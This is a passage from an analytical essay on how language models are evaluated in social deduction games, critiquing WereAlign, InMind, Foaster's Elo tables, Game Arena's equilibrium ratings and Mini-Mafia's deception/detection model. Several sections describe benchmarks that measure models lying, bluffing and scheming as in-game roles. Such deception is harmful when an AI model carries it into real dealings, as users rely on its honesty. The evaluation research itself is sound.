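### What the human knew and the model did not

Human players know their own role and whatever they have learned at night, but Song and colleagues give the models only public information and withhold hidden roles so that the prompt doesn't give away the answer.

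Their sample questions don't always give the player's role. One opens with the role, White Wolf King, while others give only a player number. In a question about player 12, the first clue that the player is a werewolf is the phrase "your Wolf teammate" in one of the options. DeepSeek-V3.2's printed reasoning treats player 12 as "implicitly a Wolf", so the model had to deduce which team it was on. In the question about player 7, the only hint of the role is likewise a mention of a pack.

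This can make it almost impossible for a model to reproduce a human's vote for the right reason. C voted for G on day 1 to hide a private finding about A. A model that doesn't know it is the Seer has nothing to hide, but it could still get full credit for matching C's vote by following the majority, without ever considering C's strategy.

The problem is smaller when the MVP is an ordinary Villager or a Seer who has already shared what they know with everyone. WereAlign could easily fix it by telling the model what the player knew, as Smolin and Wilder did, without revealing anyone else's role.

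### A test written by one of the contestants

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the speech questions and their wrong options, and then got the highest speech score, more than ten points ahead of DeepSeek-R1. It may have had an advantage, because a model may more easily follow its own phrasing or recognise mistakes it wrote on purpose.

The decision tasks offer a partial check, since their answers come from human votes and true roles. Gemini-2.5-Pro came second on vote alignment and fifth on opponent-role inference. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a smaller model from the same family, came sixth on speech but twelfth on vote alignment and eighth on inference. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, a benchmark based on live games, treated GPT-5 as the leading model.

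All this is consistent with a home advantage, but it doesn't prove one. Gemini-2.5-Pro may be better at interpreting speeches than at listing suspects. The wrong options were also designed to look plausible, and Gemini-2.5-Pro might have been more likely than other models to choose wrong answers that it judged plausible itself.

Song and colleagues' main defence is that people derived the correct answers from what the MVP did and checked the incorrect ones. However, the prompts in their appendix instruct the model to produce the correct answers as well as the questions, so it is unclear how much of the work people did. Two of the 15 sample questions also contain obvious mismatches. One is about player 12, but its options are about a different player's claim to be the Witch. Another is about why player 3 voted a certain way, but the model's printed reasoning is about a night-time killing.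 These may be slips in preparing the appendix. Testing the models on a second set of questions, written by another model, would show whether Gemini-2.5-Pro keeps its lead.

### Copying one player's reasoning

Human players can serve as a reference even if their play isn't the best. *InMind* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can learn how one person reasons and apply that style to new games. The standard is what that person thought, so the scoring doesn't depend on whether a choice was correct.

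Li and colleagues recruited 73 experienced Avalon players and randomly chose one as the subject. They recorded 30 six-player games, played by voice chat in Mandarin. In five of them, the subject watched and commented from another player's position without taking part. In the other 25, the subject played, explained their thinking in every round and wrote a reflection at the end.

Each of 11 models first wrote a profile of the subject's reasoning from the five observed games. It then used this profile in four tasks based on the other 25:

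1. Identify which anonymous player is the subject.
2. Fill in the names that Li and colleagues had removed from the subject's final reflection.
3. Fill in the missing names in the subject's notes from each round, using only what had happened up to then.
4. Infer every player's role as the game goes on.

The first task was too hard or too small to show much. DeepSeek-R1 did best, identifying the subject in six of 25 games (24%), compared with about four expected from random guessing. That difference is too small to support Li and colleagues' interpretation of the result as an early sign of reasoning that goes beyond matching similar wording. They based this interpretation partly on the fact that the model's choices seldom matched those of a simple text-similarity program.

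The result was clearer in the second task, where models did well when they could read the subject's notes from each round but were much less accurate without them. Three human experts stayed accurate in both conditions. Given a reflection that someone "never voiced doubt", for example, the experts could apparently identify that person from several rounds of play, while the models needed the notes.

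On the third task, DeepSeek-R1 was right 50% of the time and GPT-4o 44%. Adding the subject's notes from the previous round changed the models' accuracy by between −3.5 and +1.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues concluded that the models struggled to follow a developing line of thought, but the reason may instead be that the previous notes often contained little about the current round.

In the fourth task, the subject's notes helped the models infer roles. Li and colleagues also varied whether the model was given the subject's own role, the control that WereAlign needs.

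InMind records a player's reasons, so it can distinguish two people who cast the same vote for different reasons. *AVCORP* (2026), a more recent Avalon dataset about deception, argues that earlier collections of human strategy notes still don't connect what players say to why they say it. InMind partly makes this connection for the player whose reasons it records, but it has only that player's guesses about the other five players' reasons.

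InMind's scores are also weak evidence of how well a model would play. The subject's team won 56% of the 25 games, and a model that copied the subject's errors would score well. With only one subject, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a personal style or just knows how people usually play Avalon. Giving the model somebody else's profile would be a good check. If its accuracy stayed the same, it was probably not using the profile.

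### Choosing an answer and playing a game

WereAlign and InMind both test models on games that have already been played, so the model never has to write a speech that eight opponents will challenge or deal with the consequences of its last mistake. Choosing the best of nine plans is also easier than coming up with one.

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what other people believe and want. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) cites earlier work that distinguishes a literal form, predicting what others will do, from a functional form, adapting to them. Fixed questions mainly test the literal form.

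*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests modelled on a puzzle in which a child must predict where Sally will look for an object that was moved while she was away. Models' training data may include many similar puzzles. The paper instead introduces a two-player dialogue game, in which only the leading models did well. A typical error was to treat private knowledge as something both players knew. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) goes further, with a ten-round game in which an agent must influence its partner's beliefs to succeed.

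Prior exposure could also affect WereBench, since the episodes of *Panda Kill* are on YouTube and Bilibili. A model trained on a transcript or summary of an episode might have memorized who the werewolves were.

However, fixed positions have advantages over live games. Every model faces the same discussion, and an early death can't cut its test short. Evaluators can also choose rare situations, such as a werewolf with two partners and a double kill, that might come up only once in hundreds of live games. Fixed positions are therefore useful for finding out what a model fails to understand, even if they can't show how well it would play.

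They may also miss abilities that appear only in play, since a nine-option question can't show whether a model can improvise a bluff. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had newer models play many games of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf with more special roles. Patel describes evil players carrying out secret schemes together and improvising bluffs to protect them. This is one observer's account and not a measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that models are still weak at deception questions, as they were in 2025.

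Strong human players can also serve as opponents, rather than as a reference for the right choices. *Multi-agent KTO* describes a model trained for nine-player Werewolf that won 60% of its games against expert players. In blind tests of whether people could tell it from a human, its detection rate was 48.9%. Games against experts test speaking, voting and adapting together, without requiring an answer key for the best move. But the 60% is still a win rate and has all the usual problems of that measure.

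## Can many games and a better rating separate a model from its team?

A model that wins 60% of its games against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Rating systems account for the opposition by estimating all players' strengths together from who beat whom. They work well for chess, where every player wins or loses alone. Werewolf players are harder to rate because teammates share each result and the two teams start with unequal chances.

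### How results become ratings

The best-known system, Elo, turns the gap between two ratings into a probability:

chance that X beats Y = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is X's rating minus Y's. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. After each game,

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much each game changes a rating. If K is 32, beating an equally rated opponent earns 16 points and beating one rated 200 points lower earns about 8.

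The Bradley-Terry model uses the same probability formula but calculates ratings from all the games at once, choosing those that make the recorded results most likely, so the order of the games makes no difference. In both systems only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a score of 1,500 on one leaderboard can't be compared with a score of 1,500 on another.

### Shared wins and unequal teams

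If all eight players in the invented game start with the same rating and K is 32, each of the six village players gains 16 points and each werewolf loses 16. E, the first victim, therefore gains as much as C, the Seer. One game is not enough to distinguish them, but if teammates change from game to game, the rating of a player like C should slowly rise above that of a player like E.

Plain Elo also doesn't account for the village's built-in advantage, which in Game Arena's self-play games was worth 47 rating points under the balanced rules and 176 under the standard ones. Chess has a mild version of this problem because White moves first, and Game Arena handles it by giving each model White in 20 of its 40 games against each rival. This is harder in Werewolf, where four roles have to be balanced across every combination of teammates.

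One remedy is a role-conditioned rating, which means rating a model separately for each role or team it plays.

### Foaster's two ratings

Foaster, a French start-up that builds AI agents, tried this in 2025 with seven models. Its version of Werewolf has two werewolves and four village players, including a Seer and a Witch. Before the first night the players elect a mayor, who breaks ties. Foaster added the election because players otherwise have almost nothing to discuss on the first day.

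In each game, one model controls the two werewolves and another controls the whole village. Each pair of models played ten games, with each model playing the werewolves in five, so every model played 30 games as the werewolves and 30 as the village. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the overall ratings after all 210 games.

| Model | Overall | As werewolf | As villager | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
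| GPT-5 | 1492 | 1508 | 1476 | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1261 | 1163 | 1360 | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1188 | 1103 | 1273 | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1176 | 1078* | 1274 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 1173 | 1107 | 1239* | – |
| Kimi-K2 | 1130 | 1168 | 1092* | – |
| GPT-oss-120B | 980 | 930* | 1030 | 15% |

For the top three models, the overall rating is the average of the other two ratings. The starred figures are based on the assumption that this also holds for the other models.

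The separate werewolf and villager ratings show differences between roles that don't appear in the overall rating. Kimi-K2 is sixth overall and sixth as a villager, but second as a werewolf. GPT-5 leads the next-best werewolf by 340 points, but the next-best villager by only 116.

Comparing a model's two ratings with each other is riskier. The villager ratings are about 98 points higher on average, which suggests that the village won around 64% of the games. So about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 197-point advantage as a villager may come from the rules.

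Sixty games also leave a lot of room for luck. GPT-5 won 58, which is compatible with a true win rate of 89% to 99%. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 (51% to 74%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash won 31 (39% to 64%). For a model that wins about half its games, the margin of error is roughly 90 Elo points over 60 games and 125 over 30, even if the opponents' ratings are exactly right. GPT-5's first place is secure, but the models in third to sixth place are within 58 points of one another, so their order means little. Kimi-K2's second place as a werewolf could also easily be luck.

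Foaster also looked for match-ups in which one model's style beats another's. But each match-up had five games, and two evenly matched teams would finish 4–1 or 5–0 in 38% of such series.

GPT-5's rating is probably too low. The numbers in the table imply a win rate of about 87%, but it won 97% of its games. Elo ratings change by only a limited amount after each game, so GPT-5's may still have been rising when the last game ended.

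When each team runs only one model, every game is a contest between two models, which is what Elo was designed to rate. But the ratings then describe teams of identical copies. Foaster found that pairs of GPT-5-mini werewolves sometimes made almost the same accusation in almost the same words, and that good opponents noticed. Two werewolves run by different models would be less likely to give themselves away this way, so GPT-5-mini might do better with a different model as its partner.

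Clocktower Radio, a leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, also uses two-model matches and has each pair play mirrored games. In one 2026 version of its table, Kimi K2.6 led MiMo-V2.5-Pro 1747 to 1743, with margins of error of about 100 points after 34 and 26 matches. In another version, with margins of about 73 points, MiMo-V2.5-Pro led 1737 to 1712. It won 83% of its games on the good team and 50% on the evil one, while Kimi K2.6 won 69% and 62%. A single rating puts the two models close together even though their results on each team are quite different.

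### Turning the evaluation into a game

Game Arena can put several models on the same team, so it can't treat a game as a contest between two models. It uses a method that Liu, Gemp and colleagues (ICLR 2025) designed for a different problem in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. On leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, people submit prompts and vote for the better of two answers, so a model's Elo rating depends on which prompts are common. Liu and colleagues compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts that the top model handled badly. With 250 copies, the model dropped well down the Elo ranking. Under the new method, it stayed first even with 500 copies.

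The method treats evaluation as a game between three imaginary players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king and the rebel each score when their own model gives the better answer. The prompt player scores when the two answers differ in quality. Adding a copy of a prompt gives the prompt player no new option, so the result doesn't change.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replaced the prompts with the four roles in Werewolf. They started with the plain win rate of each model in each role:

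v(model, role) = games won by that model in that role ÷ games it played in that role.

The role-chooser then picks a role, and players A and B each pick a model. Their payoffs are:

- A: v(A's model, role) − v(B's model, role)
- B: the same number with the opposite sign
- role-chooser: the size of the difference, ignoring its sign

Suppose there are only two models, X and Y, and two roles. The table shows what each player earns when A picks X and B picks Y.

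| Role | X's win rate | Y's win rate | A | B | Role-chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seer | 0.62 | 0.50 | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Villager | 0.56 | 0.55 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The role-chooser earns twelve times as much from the Seer as from the Villager because the Seer role separates the two models more. If A and B pick the same model, everyone gets zero.

### Solving the game

The next step is to find an equilibrium, a pattern of choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In a Nash equilibrium, the best-known kind, the players choose independently. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues worried that a Nash equilibrium might settle on a single role, so that random noise in that role's win rates would decide the ranking.

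They use a correlated equilibrium instead. A mediator randomly draws a combination of one role and two models, and tells each player only their own part. The probabilities of the draws form an equilibrium if no player can do better by disobeying. Many sets of probabilities may qualify, so they choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the draws as evenly as equilibrium allows. This gives as many roles and models as possible a chance of being drawn.

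A model's rating is then the average amount a player would gain or lose by always picking that model while the other players follow the mediator. At an exact equilibrium, no player can gain by switching, so the best possible rating is about zero and weaker models have negative ratings.

In the example, X is better in both roles, so A and B both always pick X. The role-chooser earns nothing either way, and maximum entropy gives each role half the weight. X's rating is zero, and Y's is

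−(0.12 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = −0.065, or −6.5 percentage points.

An average over seats would count the Villager four times as heavily as the Seer, because each game has four Villagers, and would put Y only 3.2 points behind. The method does give the Seer more influence, but only because it weights the roles equally. The role-chooser's search for revealing roles has no effect, because one model is best in every role.

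Liu and colleagues anticipated this problem and penalized the rebel for picking the same model as the king. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' payoffs for Werewolf include no such penalty, and their role-chooser has less effect as one model comes closer to being best in every role.

Before solving the game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also adjust the win rates so that noisy differences count for less. They treat each win rate as a bell curve and calculate the probability that X's true win rate is higher than Y's. They give the curve's width as √(v(1 − v)), the standard deviation of a single game's result. With that width, the probability is 57% for the Seer and 51% for the Villager, so the Seer role still separates the models better.

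But an average over many games is much less uncertain than one game, and the usual formula would divide the width by the square root of the number of games. If the eight models shared the seats equally, each would have played about 3,900 games as Seer and 15,700 as Villager. With the usual formula, the probabilities would be almost 100% for the Seer and 96% for the Villager, so the Villager role would seem nearly as informative even though its gap is one-twelfth the size. The choice of formula therefore affects which roles appear important.

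Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the bootstrap to calculate margins of error. They draw 31,472 games at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate every rating. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### The ranking

The table shows the ratings from the September 2026 paper alongside Elo ratings from the same games. For the Elo ratings, a model scores a win over another when it is on the winning team and the other is on the losing team.

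| Model | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
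| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

The Elo gap between first and last is 151 points in Game Arena and 512 in Foaster's table. A model in Foaster's games controls a whole team, so it can affect the result far more than a model in Game Arena, which may fill only one of eight seats. Game Arena's smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that its models are more alike.

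These models date from February 2026 or earlier. The same two Gemini models led the public leaderboard that Kelly described, with results from 22 January 2026. Clocktower Radio includes newer models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so Game Arena's table is best read as a ranking of models from the start of 2026.

Google runs Game Arena, made the top two models, and used Gemini 3 Pro's self-play to balance the rules. The rules may therefore suit the way Gemini plays. However, anyone can check the published games, and the same paper ranks Gemini 3 Pro eighth out of ten at poker.

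### Do other methods agree?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried two voting methods. Copeland's method gives a model one point for every rival it beats more often than it loses to. Ranked pairs builds an order starting from the most lopsided pairings. Both methods ranked the models in the same order as Elo and the equilibrium ratings.

The agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same wins and losses and would share any bias in the line-ups. The two voting methods also could not have disagreed with each other, because the full data contain none of the loops that appeared in smaller samples. The order is fairly stable, though. The bootstrap samples contained only 0.047 loops on average, and only the models ranked second to fourth and the two Groks might plausibly swap places.

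Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also report that their method gives tighter intervals and separates the best models more clearly than OpenSkill, a rating system for team games, and a group version of Elo. But it has no obvious advantage over the Elo ratings in the table, since each method gives non-overlapping intervals for three of the seven pairs of neighbouring models. Only the equilibrium ratings separate Claude Opus 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Elo comes close, and only Elo separates Grok 4 from GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro's equilibrium interval is very narrow partly because the method holds the best model's rating near zero. Elo similarly fixes the rating of GPT-5 mini, at the other end of the ranking, at exactly zero.

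Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had less success when they ranked pairs of models as teammates. A pair beat another pair if both its members won and both members of the other pair lost. The results were too close to call, and three pairs tied for first under Copeland's method. The researchers suggest that missing data may be partly to blame, because 368 of the 756 comparisons never occurred. But 336 of those were impossible because the two pairs shared a model. Only 32 of the 420 possible comparisons were missing, so it is more likely that the pairs were similar in strength or needed more games.

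### Has the model been separated from its team?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call their method a "definitive, unbiased measure of model skill". It accounts for the luck of the role draw by comparing Seers with Seers and werewolves with werewolves, but it doesn't account for differences in teammates. Its only inputs are plain win rates, so if those favour a model that had better teammates, the equilibrium will too.

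Suppose X and Y are equally good Seers, and that having Gemini 3 Pro as the Doctor raises the village's chance of winning by five points. If X has this Doctor in half its games and Y in a tenth, X's win rate will be two points higher. Playing more games with the same imbalance won't remove this gap. The bootstrap won't reveal it either, because it redraws games from the same unbalanced set, so more games will only narrow the interval around a biased estimate.

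Game Arena is probably not that lopsided. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues scheduled the same number of games for each pair of models, and the 31,472 games divide evenly into 1,124 for each of the 28 pairs. But this doesn't guarantee that every model had equally good teammates in every role.

Win rates can mislead even with perfect balance. Suppose eight models fill the eight seats, one each, and a model adds the same amount to its team's chances whatever its role. When X is the Seer, Y is a teammate in five games out of seven, so X benefits if Y is strong. When X is a werewolf, Y is an opponent in six games out of seven. The gap between X's and Y's win rates is therefore three times as large when they are compared as werewolves as when they are compared as Seers, though the gap in skill is the same. Someone choosing the role that gives the largest gaps would prefer the werewolf purely because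 of this arithmetic. Game Arena let one model fill several seats, which reduces the effect, and drawing the model for each seat independently would remove it.

A more direct approach would be to estimate every model's contribution in every role at the same time, for example with

log-odds of a village win = constant + contributions of the six village players − contributions of the two werewolves.

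A model would then get less credit for winning alongside strong teammates. OpenSkill already adds up team members' skills similarly, and evaluators could give each model a separate skill for each role. The formula assumes that contributions add up, which isn't quite true in Werewolf, where a Seer's findings help little if nobody believes them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues themselves list fair credit for individual models in team games as an open problem, which is hard to reconcile with calling their method definitive.

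A rating also doesn't show why a model wins or loses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both did worse when they played the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models struggle to share what they know without attracting suspicion. Kelly credits the two leading Gemini models with noticing when a player's claims don't match that player's votes. Both explanations are plausible, but neither follows from the ratings, and testing them requires examining what happened inside the games.

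## What is learned by changing one player and holding the rest fixed?

Suppose a village wins 50% of its games, then 56% after a new model takes over as the Seer. If nothing else changed, and there were enough games to rule out luck, the new model caused the six-point increase. Ratings can only be used to estimate this effect indirectly, from games in which several players change at once. How well an evaluation isolates one player's effect depends on how much else changes between its line-ups.

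### Four line-ups

| Line-up | What it can identify | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One model in every seat | Effects of the rules or the prompt | The model's skill on each team |
| One model per team | Strength of a team of copies | The contributions of the seats |
| One tested agent among fixed companions | That agent's effect in that company | General skill and fit with those companions |
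| Mixed tables | Average results in varied company | Each model's own effect and its companions' |

In self-play, every player runs on the same model, so a change in results can't be due to one player having a better model. Game Arena's test of four rule sets relied on this. He et al. used self-play to test advice in Werewolf, with GPT-5-mini playing both teams and the werewolves receiving a playbook that the model had written after ten practice games. The werewolves' win rate rose from 37% to 67% over 60 games, and the gain can be attributed to the playbook because both teams ran on the same model. But self-play can't rank models, because a village that wins 60% of such games may have good villagers or just face poor werewolves.

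In SocialGym's tournament, a single model plays every seat on a team. Each model played each of its nine rivals six times per game, three times on each team. This compares teams fairly, but it can't show how much any one player affected the result. The vote accuracies from those games also describe whole villages, not individual players.

Rahimirad and colleagues tested one agent at a time with human players. Fifteen groups of three people played 30 games of Avalon in total, 15 with GRAIL and 15 with an agent built on a reasoning model. GRAIL won 67% of its games and the other agent won 27%. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 15. In the earlier test, where GRAIL's three teammates were older LLM agents, its team won only 23% of games. The opponents also differed, but the contrast suggests that neither win rate should be treated as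 a measure of GRAIL alone.

Game Arena's Werewolf tables are mixed. No two games make a clean comparison, but a model's average at least covers many kinds of companions.

### What one player adds

A player's marginal contribution is the team's result with that player minus its result without them. It can depend heavily on who else is there. In this invented example, a strong or a weak model plays the Seer and the Doctor, and the four Villagers stay the same:

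| Seer | Doctor | Village win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 40% |
| Strong | Weak | 46% |
| Weak | Strong | 42% |
| Strong | Strong | 60% |

The strong Seer adds 6 points with a weak Doctor and 18 with a strong one, perhaps because a strong Doctor keeps the Seer alive longer. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that one fixed number per player can't account for every team's result when players interact like this.

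The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average amount a player adds on joining the team, taken over every order in which the strong players could join one at a time. Here the Seer's value is (6 + 18) ÷ 2 = 12 points and the Doctor's is (2 + 14) ÷ 2 = 8. The method's main attraction is that these values add up to the whole gain from 40% to 60%. The drawback is the number of teams to test, which is four for two seats and 64 for the village's six.

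The absent player also has to be replaced, because Werewolf with seven players is a different game. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) suggests using either a stand-in that does the minimum the role allows or a weaker model of the same type. The choice affects how valuable the original player appears, since almost any Seer looks valuable compared with one that never reports a finding.

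Swapping each player only once takes less computation, but it gives misleading scores when players duplicate one another. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three agents that all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them doesn't change the result, so each gets a score of zero, whereas the Shapley value gives each a third of the 14 points. The same could happen to three Villagers who have all spotted the same werewolf.

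*Agents that Matter* (2026) compared the two methods on teams of LLM agents doing practical tasks. The average agreement between their rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.75 when the researchers removed an agent and 0.57 when they replaced its model. Even so, both methods ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings, so single swaps may be enough to find the strongest member of a team.

### Game Arena's substitution index

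Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried to get the effect of a swap out of games they had already played. They sort the players of each game into four groups by role: the two werewolves, the four Villagers, the Seer and the Doctor. A group's value is the share of its games that it won. The substitution index for models *a* and *b* is then

S(a, b) = average of [value with *b* in *a*'s place − original value],

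taken over all the groups that contain *a*. Here are three invented pairs of werewolves, with model Y replacing model X:

| Original pair | Win rate | New pair | Win rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and M | 50% | Y and M | 54% | +4 |
| X and N | 40% | Y and N | 46% | +6 |
| X and X | 45% | Y and X | 44% | −1 |

The index is (4 + 6 − 1) ÷ 3 = +3 points, so Y is better on average, though not as a partner for X. When X holds both seats, the swap replaces it in only one of them.

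A positive number here favours bringing in *b*. The text of the Game Arena paper follows this convention, but its formula subtracts the new team's value from the old one's. The formula would give −3 for the same data, and a positive number would favour keeping *a*.

In all four roles, replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved results. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 were also strong replacements for any model except Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning were generally weak teammates. Results for the two Claude models were mixed and depended partly on the role.

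The index is less controlled than its name suggests, because no game was replayed with Y in X's seat. A group's value is an average over all its games, regardless of which models held the other roles. If X and M faced weaker villages than Y and M did, the index is biased towards X. The Seer and the Doctor are each alone in their group, so for them the index is the difference between two models' win rates in that role. Those win rates are also used to calculate the game-theoretic ratings, so broad agreement between the index and the leaderboard is to be expected.

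There is also little data for each group of Villagers. Eight models can form 330 different groups of four, and if all were equally common, each would have about 95 games and a margin of error of ten percentage points. Averaging over many groups removes much of this noise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adopted the index after they ranked pairs of teammates and got inconclusive results, with no data for about 48% of the comparisons.

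### Mini-Mafia

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, first released in September 2025, swaps one player at a time in a game small enough to test many swaps. Mini-Mafia has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a random villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors then speak in random order for two rounds and vote without seeing one another's votes. The town wins if the mafioso is voted out, and chance decides a tie.

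This leaves each survivor with one task. The detective knows who the mafioso is and has to reveal it convincingly. The mafioso has to deceive the villager, who doesn't know either player's role and has to detect which of them is lying.

Ten models, all now superseded, can fill the three seats in 1,000 ways. The researchers played 100 games with each of 140 line-ups, always giving at least two seats to the same model. To test villagers, for example, they had GPT-5 Mini play both the detective and the mafioso, and tried each of the ten models as the villager. They repeated this with four other background models, and tested the other two roles in the same way. The table shows how many games out of 100 the town won with two of the models as the villager.

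| Model playing both other roles | Town wins with Grok 3 Mini as villager | Town wins with Claude Sonnet 4 as villager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 98 | 70 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 92 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 76 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 70 | 42 |

Grok 3 Mini was the best detector of the ten models, with 85.7% of its votes correct. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst, at 50.6%, about what a villager would get by guessing between two suspects.

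These two percentages slightly exaggerate the gap, because the two models seem to have played with different mixes of other players. Grok 3 Mini was also a background model, so it played the villager in 2,300 games, many of them with itself as the detective, while Claude Sonnet 4 played the villager in only 500. In the five match-ups that both faced, the town won 84% of games with Grok 3 Mini and 54% with Claude Sonnet 4, still a gap of 30 percentage points.

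GPT-5 Mini was the best at disclosing its role as the detective, which it revealed in the first round of discussion in 99.8% of games. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst and did not reveal the role at all in 69.9% of games.

### Why votes and outcomes nearly coincide

The detective normally votes for the mafioso and the mafioso for the detective, so the villager's vote decides the game. Over Grok 3 Mini's 2,300 games as the villager, the town won 85.8%, almost exactly the model's vote accuracy.

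Win rate and vote accuracy can still differ if the mafioso votes for the villager and the villager votes for the detective. Each player then receives one vote, and the town wins the tie-break a third of the time. In one such game, a mafioso played by Mistral 7B answered the detective's accusation by recounting a dream about a red rose. The villager voted for the detective anyway, and the town won on the tie-break. Ties like this probably explain why Claude Sonnet 4's town won 54% of its games although only 51% of its votes were right.

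### How the model infers three abilities

The researchers give each model three numbers: *m* for deceiving as the mafioso, *d* for disclosing as the detective and *v* for detecting as the villager. They then assume that the mafia's chance of winning, *p*, follows

logit(p) = v × (m − d),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If the mafioso and the detective are equally convincing, or if *v* is zero, the mafia wins half the time. Otherwise a larger *v* makes the more convincing speaker more likely to win:

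| m − d | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (detective more convincing) | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| +1 (mafioso more convincing) | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The ten models have 30 such numbers in total. The researchers start with a broad guess for each and use Bayesian inference to find the values that best explain the results of all 14,000 games. A model's *m* is, roughly, what its results as the mafioso have in common across different detectives and villagers. Adding the same amount to every *m* and *d* would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers set the average *m* to zero. They also set the average *v* to one.

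To test the formula, they repeatedly fitted it to 112 of the line-ups and predicted the other 28. The predictions typically missed the true win rate by 8.5 percentage points, which is respectable because, with 100 games per line-up, even perfect predictions would miss by about 4.5 points through luck. The average squared error was 76.6% lower than a simple baseline's. The paper describes this baseline as always predicting 50%, but its raw results fit a tougher baseline that always predicts the mafia's average win rate of 35%. No line-up had three different models, so the test can't show whether the formula works for such games.

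The name "detection" for *v* is a little misleading, because *v* measures how strongly a villager responds to the more convincing speaker, whether or not that speaker is honest. A villager with a high *v* is fooled more often when the mafioso argues better than the detective (bottom row of the table). In these games a high *v* usually led to correct votes because the detectives had the advantage and the town won 65% of the time.

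### What the small game leaves out

Mini-Mafia has no second night, so a detective gains nothing by waiting. In the invented game, C hid its role on day 1 and used the extra night to find the second werewolf. A model that always reveals its role at once would get the top score for disclosure in Mini-Mafia but could play the Seer poorly. Mini-Mafia also gives players no choice of whom to kill or investigate, no partner to protect and no voting record to study.

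Details of the set-up affect the results even in a game this simple. Detectives' win rate was 7.1 percentage points higher when they spoke last, and players called Bob had a win rate 2.2 points higher than players called Diana. When the researchers cut the instructions from about 800 words to 12, the models' new deception scores correlated with the original ones at only about 0.5. A fair swap therefore has to keep the prompt the same and balance names and speaking order.

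### Playing the same deal twice

One way to balance the draw is to give both models the same roles and speaking order. A game program draws these with random numbers generated from a starting number, called a seed, so reusing the seed repeats the draw. Game Arena does something similar in poker, where two models play each series of hands twice, swapping cards and seats in between. He and colleagues also tested their playbooks on matching deals.

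Pairing reduces the number of games needed only if the same deal tends to produce the same result, and in Werewolf that tendency may be slight. In the 200 paired games of *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, the village won both games of a pair 20 times, compared with about 16 expected if the games in a pair were unrelated. By that measure, pairing reduced the number of games needed by about a tenth.

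A seed fixes the draw of roles but not what the players say. Suppose a new model takes F's seat in the invented game and accuses C on day 1, whereas the old model accused B. Every later prompt contains that accusation. C may have to come forward a day early, the vote may change, and the werewolves may choose another victim. By the second night, the two games may have little in common except the roles.

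### Replaying from a saved position

Evaluators can postpone this divergence by starting from the middle of a game. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used this method to test whether the wording of a player's speeches affects the other players' decisions:

1. The researchers played 30 games and saved the position at the start of each day.
2. They chose one living player and replayed the day from the saved position, rewriting that player's speeches in a different style.
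3. They reused all the other players' earlier responses up to the first rewritten speech. From there on, every response was new.
4. They repeated this with each living player as the chosen speaker.

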